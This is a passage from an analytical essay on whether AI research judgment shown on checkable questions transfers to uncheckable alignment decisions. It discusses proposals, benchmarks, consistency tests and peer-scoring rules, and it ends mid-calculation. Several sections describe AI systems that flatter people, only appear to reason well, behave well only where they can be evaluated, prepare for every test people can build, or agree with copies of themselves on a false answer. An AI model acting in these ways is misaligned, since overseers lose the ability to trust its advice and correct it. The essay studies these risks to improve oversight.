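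The calculation assumes that premises 1 to 4 hold, that the 40 reference answers are correct, and that the late-settled questions are like the ones that remain open. The last assumption might be wrong, since questions that get settled may be easier or closer to experiment. Suppose there is an even chance that performance on the late-settled questions gives no evidence about performance on the open ones, and that the 28 right answers do not change this chance. Expected accuracy on the open questions is then halfway between 62.5% and 74%, or about 68%.

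The 40 questions also have to be independent. If they come in groups of five and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much evidence as about 18 independent questions. The odds then fall to roughly 4 to 1, and expected accuracy falls to 70%.

Allowing only two possible accuracies also makes the evidence look stronger. If every accuracy between 50% and 75% is equally likely at the start, the expected accuracy is again 62.5%, but 28 right answers raise it only to about 67%. A result of 70% fits many intermediate values well, so it no longer clearly favors accuracies near 75%.

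The even starting odds are also an assumption. Someone with good reason to think that skill on checkable questions usually carries over might start at 80% for general judgment, which gives an expected accuracy of 70% before any of the 40 questions. Evidence about how often such skill carries over, in people or in other AI systems, could therefore help the group head more than another thousand checkable questions.

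## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

Transfer is the carrying over of skill shown on one kind of question to another kind. For two-way questions, where guessing scores 50%, a simple measure is how much of a system's lead over guessing survives the change:

transfer = (accuracy on the new questions − 50%) / (accuracy on the old questions − 50%)

If guessing would get 50% right, a system that gets 80% of the old questions right and 65% of the new ones keeps 15 of its 30 points above chance, so its transfer is 50%. The new questions may be harder for everyone, so the system should be compared with human experts. If the experts also drop from 80% to 65%, the system's skill has carried over as well as theirs. When the new questions are uncheckable, nobody can calculate accuracy on them, so people have to argue about transfer or measure it on substitute questions.

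### Four ways in which questions differ

Suppose the head of the interpretability group uses a model's score on *TasteVal* to decide how much to trust its advice on a research programme. The advice differs from the test questions in subject, time span, difficulty and checkability, and each difference could make the model less skilled.

Accuracy can drop sharply when the subject changes, even if every question has a measured answer. The model that Mule and colleagues trained to compare research ideas fell from 77% to 49% accuracy on new fields, although the new pairs also included more closely matched ideas. Time span matters too, and the experts in Tetlock's early research fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. Difficulty is a separate factor, since a model may solve a one-day programming problem but fail at a one-month problem that a computer can mark just as easily.

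Checkability is different from the other three, because leaving an answer unchecked does not by itself make it worse. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments, has an AI predict all the results, and then runs only 50 of the experiments, chosen at random. The unchecked predictions should be about as accurate as the checked ones, provided the AI did not know which experiments the laboratory would run.

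Real uncheckable questions are not a random sample like this. People can't check them because the concepts are vague, the result is years away, or the decisive experiment is too dangerous. Developers therefore have few right answers to train a model on. People have also had little chance to learn from their mistakes on such questions, so their writing about them is probably a worse guide.

### Reasons to expect transfer

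The simplest reason to expect skill to carry over is that the same model answers both kinds of question. Predicting an experiment's result and assessing a safety case both require it to weigh conflicting evidence, notice unstated assumptions and recognize when two findings share a flaw. If training on checkable questions improves these abilities, it should also improve the model's answers to questions nobody can check.

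Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research as well as top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If he is right, the most dangerous AIs will be able to do this research, and the difficulty will be getting them to do it on people's behalf. But his argument has little bearing on weaker systems, which developers may want to rely on much earlier.

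Carlsmith also thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. For that part of the work, skill shown in other sciences should transfer more easily. Companies that want to automate other sciences will also face evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that solutions developed there may arrive too late if AI progress is very fast. He adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

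The group head's choice between the two interpretability programmes is partly conceptual, so the resemblance to ordinary science helps with only part of it.

### Rewarding good reasoning instead of right answers

One objection to automating alignment research is "garbage in, garbage out". Developers want an AI's help because they don't know how to do the research themselves, so an AI trained on their judgments may repeat their mistakes. In *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), Josh Clymer answers that developers can reward the way an agent reaches its beliefs. A grader who doesn't know the answer to a question may still recognise whether an agent responded sensibly to evidence and identified the important uncertainties.

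Developers would first give agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether to legalise guns. They would train several agents under slightly different conditions to reduce the influence of any one grader's bias. When the developers faced a decision such as whether to deploy a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results and give a combined answer.

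The proposal requires agents that are mostly earnest from the start, rather than already aiming for the highest possible score or for power, and that stay earnest as their research grows too complex for people to follow. Clymer suggests that agents could monitor one another for drift and correct it, with people stepping in during the early stages. To meet his standard for success, the agents need only reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them.

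Clymer would also test whether the method works. Developers could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 they can discover. Success would be good evidence of ability, but weaker evidence that the agents report what they believe. In Clymer's example, an agent might know far more than any person about the effects of abolishing the minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear. He finds it plausible that AIs will be "egregiously sycophantic by default", so honesty is the most important condition, and the test of ability can't confirm it.

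A critic in the online discussion objected that agents trained this way would learn to *look* as if they reason well. Telling good reasoning from a good imitation takes time and expertise, as it does with any other research output. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes will find them, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes in training. This reply is more convincing for graders' random errors, which average out over many judgments, than for biases they share. If graders all prefer a confident tone, training reproduces that preference however many judgments developers collect.

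The same critic argued that an AI must not be able to tell original research apart from work that people know how to evaluate, because otherwise it could behave well only on the work they can evaluate. Hiding the difference would mean withholding so much knowledge that the AI might become useless as a research assistant.

### The case against relying on transfer

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if no AI is scheming. Assessing each new generation of agents involves what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success.

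When human judgment is systematically wrong, human feedback trains the errors into the model. Not all fuzzy tasks have this problem. People struggle to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one reliably and can teach a model to do the same. Bowkis and colleagues use this distinction to answer people who expect training on mathematics and code to improve fuzzy work too, and who point out that models already write well. Writing is fuzzy, but people can judge it, so direct feedback explains the models' success better than transfer does.

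Alignment research has more of these tasks than research on making AI more capable. Researchers who want to raise a model's benchmark score can train it and look at the score, but they can't find out whether a very capable model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance and watching. They have to test something else, such as the model's honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge what the result implies.

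Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors of judgment to be harder to find than a human researcher's. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Agents may also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

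Linked errors make this worse. Findings that rely on the same theory of how models behave can be wrong together, so an agent may judge each one correctly and still be badly wrong about whether a model is safe.

Because developers may not get a chance to reverse a mistaken deployment, the agents have to do the hard-to-check tasks well the first time.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to achieve this. One is to train agents on a proxy, a related task that is easier to mark, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then try to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, an agent can become excellent at predicting their results without learning much about honesty. Any record of predicting experiments has the same problem, because it measures how well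 the agent understands what the experiments measured.

The other way is to improve supervision, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can judge. Some parts will still require difficult judgment, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine uncertain answers whose errors may be linked.

### Replies to the case against

One reply is that people would have many of the same problems without AI. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considers the objection that the extent of disagreement among safety researchers shows good judgment is very hard to achieve. He thinks many thoughtful researchers would have good enough judgment despite their disagreements, and that poor choices would mainly slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five. That may be true of choosing research directions, where a team can notice its mistake and change course, but it is much less reassuring about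 a decision to deploy.

Greenblatt also points out that developers can run experiments on AIs that nobody can run on people. They could give AIs different habits of reasoning, control what information each one has, and compare how well they predict. Testing whether a style of thinking would have worked in the past normally requires finding people who thought that way and recorded their predictions, but developers might be able to simulate those predictions with AIs. The comparison would still use questions with known answers, so it would reduce but not eliminate the uncertainty about whether skill carries over to uncheckable questions.

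Carlsmith's plan to start with checkable research also responds to the concern that skill may not carry over to uncheckable questions, because automated researchers could run experiments on how it carries over, how to supervise difficult work and how to detect scheming. This is probably the best use of a skill that has been shown only on checkable questions. But someone still has to judge what the experiments imply for a more capable model, which is one of the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

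The case against carryover is plausible, but it is mostly theoretical and doesn't establish how large the effects will be. AI errors might be only slightly harder to find than human ones, in which case the speed and quantity of AI research could make up for them.

Transfer would also matter less if AIs only had to speed up research. In the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research*, Greenblatt guessed that AIs with no interesting ideas, but able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, could speed up safety work five to ten times. Another commenter doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. If a share f of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before,

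speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If half of alignment research is conceptual and stays with people, automating the rest can at most double the speed of the work. A fivefold speed-up would require automating at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%.

### Evidence from current models

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* seem to show a large gap between AI judgment on checkable questions and on less checkable ones. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, but Baig and colleagues found in *TASTE* that it was near chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred.

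Several differences besides checkability could explain this. A model sees the result of each *TasteVal* experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from a bad idea, whereas on *TASTE* it makes a single judgment without feedback. *TasteVal* also uses a measured score as its answer key, while *TASTE* uses the opinions of researchers who often disagree. Opus 5 did better on *TASTE* when the instructions asked for its own judgment, though still not as well as people. The *TASTE* results don't include Opus 5.5, the strongest model on *TasteVal*, so its performance on the two tests can't be compared.

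A fairer comparison would change only the feedback. The four *TasteVal* tasks with a hidden metric come closest to this, and Opus 5's compute multiplier fell by about half on them. This suggests that some of its skill depends on seeing a score, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

Even for checkable research, it matters a lot how far the *TasteVal* results carry over. Its developers put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They assumed that the trend continues and that the multiplier reflects experimental taste at the leading laboratories. This is a strong assumption because they designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to verify.

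METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested judgment in a different way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

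The result for designing evaluations is especially important because that work is a large part of alignment research. How bad the result is depends on how often METR's staff would find a person's work on the same task useful. Both results are compatible with two explanations. Judgment may improve along with coding but a year or two later, in which case a good coding record suggests that good judgment will follow. Or training on checkable tasks may leave judgment unchanged, in which case coding scores could keep rising without being evidence of better judgment.

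### Designing a study and choosing its question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared two kinds of research judgment within one field. In their test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good work, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. AI graders and doctoral candidates in the field then compared the AI proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The doctoral candidates were chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well.

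For each pair, graders said which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. GPT-4 and other early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Nearly all the leading models released from January 2026 onward did better than Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who a change affects.

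Their choice of questions improved much less. According to Yang (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design but less than half on the value of the question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on questions. Even that could be luck. If all 19 models were exactly as good as Snyder, the chance that at least one would look significantly better in a conventional test is

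1 − 0.975¹⁹ ≈ 38%

assuming that the 19 results are independent. The newer Fable 5.2 did not clearly beat him.

Skill at designing studies seems not to have carried over to choosing questions, but the choice of opponent may exaggerate the difference. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods for separating cause from correlation have improved since then, so his designs may be easier to beat than a current researcher's. His questions may be harder to beat than most, since they come from papers that became highly cited, probably in part because other people found the questions important.

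Human grades are also a weak standard for judging research questions. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the graders about which questions were better, and they wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target. Still, the graders as a group seem to have had some preference for Snyder's questions, since most models won fewer than half of their comparisons, and random choices would have given each model about half. When experts can't agree on what a good question is, a low score may mean that the model lacks judgment or that it has different priorities.

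### Weak teachers and harder tasks

Researchers can study transfer more directly by hiding answers they already have. In experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, they train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, including the mistakes, and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

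A common measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% after learning from the teacher, and the same student would get 90% after training on correct labels, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that only copied its teacher would get 60% and recover none of it.

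Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 research in which AI agents already optimise measures of alignment like this one. Success at that work would be valuable, but the agents would again be improving a number that somebody else chose, so it wouldn't show that they could tell whether the measure was the right one. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. If one of those has a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect all the research that relies on it.

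A weak model's mistakes may also differ from the mistakes people make when supervising a stronger AI. A student might easily learn to ignore its teacher's random errors but still learn an error that looks convincing to everyone.

### Weakening oversight on purpose

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes a broader experiment in which developers deliberately vary how well they supervise training and measure how the models perform on tasks that are harder to check. They would start with a subject where a thorough check is possible but expensive. They could then train several copies of a model on the same tasks, giving the graders different amounts of time or expertise for each copy, and use the thorough check to test every copy on harder tasks. They could also vary the length of the training tasks and the model's ability. A graph of the results would show how performance falls as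 the test tasks move further beyond what the graders could handle.

For example, suppose the horizontal axis shows how many times longer a thorough check of a test task takes than the graders spent on each training task. Accuracy on two-way questions is 80% when the two times are equal, 76% when the check takes four times as long, and 72% when it takes 16 times as long. Each fourfold increase costs four points. If graders spent two hours on each training task and a real project would take an expert 2,000 hours to check, the ratio is 1,000. That is about five fourfold increases, so a straight line predicts an accuracy of

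80% − 5 × 4% = 60%

This prediction is very uncertain even if the line really is straight. With 500 independent questions at each of the three points, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 71%, so it includes both guessing and fairly good judgment.

The line may also bend, with accuracy falling gently up to a ratio of 50 and collapsing after that. This could happen if graders with a few hours can catch most bad arguments but miss the most persuasive errors on much longer projects. The three measured points would look the same whether or not it happened. Greenblatt doubts that the results will be clean enough for a clear graph and expects developers to rely on their best guess. He would prefer a training method whose results hardly depend on the quality of oversight. Such a method would give a nearly flat line, which would be safer to extend than a steep one, although it could still drop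 sharply further along.

The experiment should be good at catching one important failure, in which a model learns habits that please its graders and also happen to do well on the developers' tests. If this has happened, copies with weaker oversight should do noticeably worse, which would warn developers that slightly better oversight isn't a real solution. Developers can check their own choices for the same problem by using a quick test to choose a training method, then scoring the results with a better test. If the score drops by more than the quick test's random errors can explain, they have been selecting methods that benefit from that test's flaws.

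It would be much worse at catching a model that works out which tests people can construct and prepares for all of them. Such a model could do well at every point on the graph, because every point requires a check people can carry out. For this case, Greenblatt suggests examining the model's internal reasoning, or deceiving it about what developers can test and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

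The graph can therefore justify extrapolating the trend to somewhat harder tasks in a similar subject, with a similar model and the same training method. Extrapolating further requires a reason to think that nothing important changes beyond that range. Some questions also have no place on the graph's axis. Greenblatt notes that in conceptual work and philosophy, people often can't get a highly accurate answer even with much more effort. An expert could spend 2,000 hours on the choice between the two interpretability programmes and still not know which was right.

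## Testing judgment on questions whose answers will not arrive in time

When nobody can grade an AI's advice in time, people can still test its judgment on related tasks. The head of the interpretability group could check whether the AI reaches findings that examiners have withheld from it, recognises good arguments, gives consistent probabilities, agrees with other capable judges, or accurately predicts events that will happen sooner and are relevant to the decision. Each test catches some AIs with poor judgment but misses others.

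### Withheld findings

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests testing AIs in fields that people understand better than alignment, such as string theory. Developers would keep a field's later findings out of the training data and see whether the AI reaches them by itself. If filtering proves too difficult, they could use a model trained only on old text. Greenblatt expects these tests to be the most thorough, because examiners could watch an AI make progress in a field with no settled methods and still check the results. He also expects them to take much more work to set up than other tests.

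For example, in 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea, partly because nobody could explain what would move them. In the 1960s, magnetic measurements of the sea floor settled the question in favour of drift. An examiner could give a model only the evidence available in 1925 and ask how likely it is that the continents have moved, and what evidence would settle the question. A model with good judgment might give more weight to the matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic than most geologists did. But a model that simply favours bold theories would also pass, unless the examiner included some that turned out to be wrong.

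Geologists could settle this question because ships could measure the sea floor. Questions that no instrument could reach were more likely to stay open, so settled questions may not represent the rest. Suppose a field once had 100 open two-way questions of two kinds:

| Kind of question | Number | Settled since | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to evidence | 40 | 25 | 85% |
| Far from evidence | 60 | 5 | 55% |

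On the 30 settled questions, the AI's expected accuracy is

(25 × 85% + 5 × 55%) / 30 = 80%

On the 70 questions still open, it is

(15 × 85% + 55 × 55%) / 70 ≈ 61%

The examiner could report results on the two kinds of question separately, but five settled questions are far too few to show whether the AI's accuracy on the remote kind is 55% or 85%.

Alignment may have few good precedents in any field. Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood Research, points out that much of the work concerns AIs more capable than any human, which have no obvious reference class. Greenblatt thinks historical examples are also a poor test of strategic decisions. He suggests that if strategic decision-making were the only ability left to test, people could keep making those decisions for a while and accept that work would go more slowly.

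His other source of withheld findings is unpublished conceptual research. He names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, and thinks their unpublished work may resemble the research that is hardest to check. An examiner could give an AI a project's starting question and see whether it reproduces or improves on the findings.

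The model is unlikely to have read these findings, but they are only what some researchers concluded. A model that had learned an organisation's outlook from its published writing might reach the same conclusions, including any mistaken ones. A model that found a real flaw in the project would get credit only if the examiner recognised the flaw.

### Arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to it works. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this idea to build a test for subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. They collected short texts that each defend a position, added critiques, and rated every critique by hand from 0 to 1. The ratings include how central the disputed point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique's claims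 are correct.

One of the texts contains a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what somebody believes, and three raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. They did not need to settle whether facts can ever establish duties to score these critiques. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

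To measure agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences in seven to eight hours of meetings. Their final ratings were within 0.3 of each other on all but three critiques. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, which is good evidence for the basic idea. But they were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more.

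In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined a larger version of this test with two others.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Answer logically linked questions consistently | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

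Guessing scores 0 on the index. The LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and developers have released stronger models since August.

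The gap to the ceiling is wider on the harder benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, which is about 97 on a scale where guessing (40%) counts as zero. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench, it averaged about 68 on the other two benchmarks, where the combined ceiling is about 89. DTBench concerns situations such as an agent making a choice that an exact copy of it is also making. The subject is philosophical, but the scored questions have objectively correct answers, so a high score is further evidence about checkable questions.

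A poor judge of arguments could do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote them. In the 2025 version, critiques written by AI models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong. In the newer version, Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model could also raise its score by learning Cooper's standards.

In the 2025 work, Cooper and colleagues also compared the same models with and without a reasoning mode, which lets a model think at length before it answers. The mode sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by little. Their best guess was that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit does not transfer to conceptual questions. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

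Even a perfect judge of individual arguments can reach a bad conclusion. An AI might correctly rate all nine known objections to a safety case as weak, but the case still fails if a tenth objection, which nobody has written down, is decisive. The LMCA data can also be used to test whether models find new arguments. One model writes an argument, and another grades it after seeing examples that people have rated. The researchers hope to add this test to the index.

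### Consistent probabilities

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. An examiner might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that a safety case is sound, and another copy how likely it is that the case is sound *and* that regulators will accept it. If the copies answer 30% and 40%, at least one is wrong, because two claims cannot be more likely to both be true than either is alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints like this one, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that people checked and approved.

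Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent a set of answers is. They gave models a stock's recent returns and asked about the next day's return. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a loss of at most one standard deviation and a 38.33% chance of a gain of less than one. It gave the combined range an 81.67% chance, although the two parts add up to 78.33%.

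A gambler could buy bets on the two halves for 0.7833 and sell a bet on the whole range for 0.8167. Whatever the stock did, the bets would cancel and the gambler would keep the difference. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Its guaranteed profit per unit staked is

(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

This number is also a minimum error, because whatever the correct probabilities are, at least one of the model's three answers must be off by at least 1.1 percentage points. Finding this error doesn't require waiting for an outcome, and Andrews and Sarkar applied the same test to a single day's return up to ten years away.

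A judge can pass the consistency test and still be wrong by any amount. Suppose one judge gives the ambitious interpretability programme a 90% chance of success and an 80% chance of success within five years, while another gives it 10% and 5%. Both judges are perfectly consistent, but they can't both be close to the truth. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is consistent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

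Some rules are also easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules. A forecaster who always says 50% satisfies the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails the rule for conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

The left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.5. This rule was also more informative than the rule about opposites. The correlation between breaking it and having a worse Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a small range of forecasters from 2024, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

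The stock study found a similar link across 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and error. The outcomes may have been in the training data of some of those models, since that data extended past the forecast dates.

The link between consistency and judgment looks much weaker on conceptual questions. Caspar Oesterheld reworded 398 of the critiques in the LMCA dataset and checked whether models rated both wordings alike. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and poor judgment of arguments was 0.38, so inconsistency accounted for only about 14% of the variation in judgment. The correlation fell to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, although it had done no better than chance at ranking critiques in the 2025 tests. Oesterheld adjusted his measure for how much each model's ratings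 varied, because a model that gave every critique the same rating would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

Consistency also becomes less informative once someone aims for it. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts followed that rule better but were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Andrews and Sarkar removed nearly all of one model's inconsistency by asking all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt, so the model could make its numbers add up without any new information about the stock. An examiner should therefore put linked questions to separate copies of the model. Adding irrelevant remarks to the prompts is also useful, because some remarks, such as one that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", made the same model far less consistent.

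### Scores from other judges

An examiner can also score a forecaster against other good forecasters. This is faster than building a track record, which by the estimate in Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* takes around 100 resolved questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a version for questions that may never resolve. They divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast:

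penalty = (own forecast − other group's median)²

If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully and report what they find, the best way to predict them is to do the same.

Reciprocal scoring worked well in an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching other forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcome, and both groups beat people whose reward did not depend on accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes.

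However, the people under reciprocal scoring had to match a panel of superforecasters, and the panel's reward depended on the real outcomes. The experiment's incentives therefore still depended partly on real outcomes, which would be impossible if nobody ever learned them.

Without that link, forecasters can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they earn a prize only when all three agree, each answer is stable, because anyone who gives a different one loses the prize. 500 million is the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the modelling.

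The rule can also discourage people from using information that only they have. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language might ignore it, expecting the other group to have missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the team is 50 copies of one model that all search the same way, either all of them find it or none do, and the chance of missing it is still 90%. Each copy can also predict the others almost perfectly from its own answer, so the copies would receive tiny penalties even if they were all wrong.

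Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, described a rule that does not simply reward agreement. Respondents answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

answer score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. The rule relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) reports that people who truly hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. People who don't hold it therefore tend to underestimate how common it is, which gives those who do hold it a reason to say so.

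In one of Prelec's examples, ten people privately choose between two paintings, and seven prefer painting A. If the group predicted that 80% would choose A, that answer scores ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. Painting B, which 30% chose against a predicted 20%, scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. People with a minority preference therefore have no reason to hide it.

Under the rule's assumptions, honest answers earn the highest expected score, but an honest answer can be mistaken. Suppose 90% of a group of AI copies share a flawed view of a safety case, and the group predicted that 80% would. The flawed view scores 0.12 and the correct one scores −0.69. If all the copies give the same answer and predict that they will, they all score zero and the examiner learns nothing.

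Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method to language models. A small judge model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer as a reference. The second model earns

ln P(first model's answer, given the second's) − ln P(first model's answer)

They used these scores to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it judged. This is encouraging for supervising more capable AIs, but the researchers checked truthfulness on questions with known answers.

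On a question with no known answer, two models with the same false belief would reward each other. If one model's answer raises the probability the judge gives to the other's answer from 50% to 95%, the first model earns ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64 whether or not the answer is true. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still close to the best strategy when models have different views of the world. But the proof requires a large pool of models and judges whose views are independent draws from the same population. Copies of one model do not meet this requirement, and models from different companies may not either if they learned from much the same text.

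### Early markers

Another approach is to score predictions about nearer events that bear on a distant question. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose testing how well forecasters judge which questions would be most informative.

For the group head, the distant question might be whether the ambitious interpretability programme will support a sound safety case by 2036. An early marker might be whether researchers in the programme can find a flaw that colleagues have secretly planted in a mid-sized model by the end of 2027. Suppose the marker has a 70% chance of appearing if the programme will eventually succeed and a 50% chance if it will not. Someone who starts at 30% for eventual success should move to

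(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 37.5%

if the marker appears, and to about 20% if it does not. The group head would learn something, but probably not enough to change the decision.

The marker is even less useful for choosing between judges. A judge who gives the programme a 30% chance of success should give the marker a 56% chance of appearing, and one who gives the programme 80% should give the marker 66%, so a 50-point disagreement about 2036 becomes a 10-point disagreement about 2027. If they disagreed this way about many unrelated programmes, each with one such marker, it would take about 140 markers on average for the evidence to favour the better judge by 20 to 1. With markers that appear 95% of the time before success and 10% before failure, about eight would be enough.

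Links weaken quickly when they form a chain. The strength of a link can be measured by how much the first event changes the probability of the second. Suppose eventual success raises the chance of good results on frontier models in 2030 by 40 percentage points, and those results raise the chance that the 2027 marker appeared by 50 points. If the marker depends on eventual success only through the 2030 results, the whole chain has a strength of

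0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

which is the 20-point difference between 70% and 50% in the example. Two fairly strong links have become one weak one.

The strength of each link is also a judgment, and it may be impossible to check. An AI could predict every marker correctly and still be wrong about what the markers imply. For example, a correct forecast that the sparse autoencoders' error would fall would not have shown whether they were useful.

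Conditional forecasts are closer to the group head's decision, but they can mislead about cause and effect even when the forecaster is excellent. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. Suppose a severe and a mild wave are equally likely and would kill 400,000 and 100,000 people without a mandate. A mandate prevents a tenth of the deaths, and governments impose one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The correct forecasts are

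deaths if there is a mandate = 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000

deaths if there is no mandate = 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000

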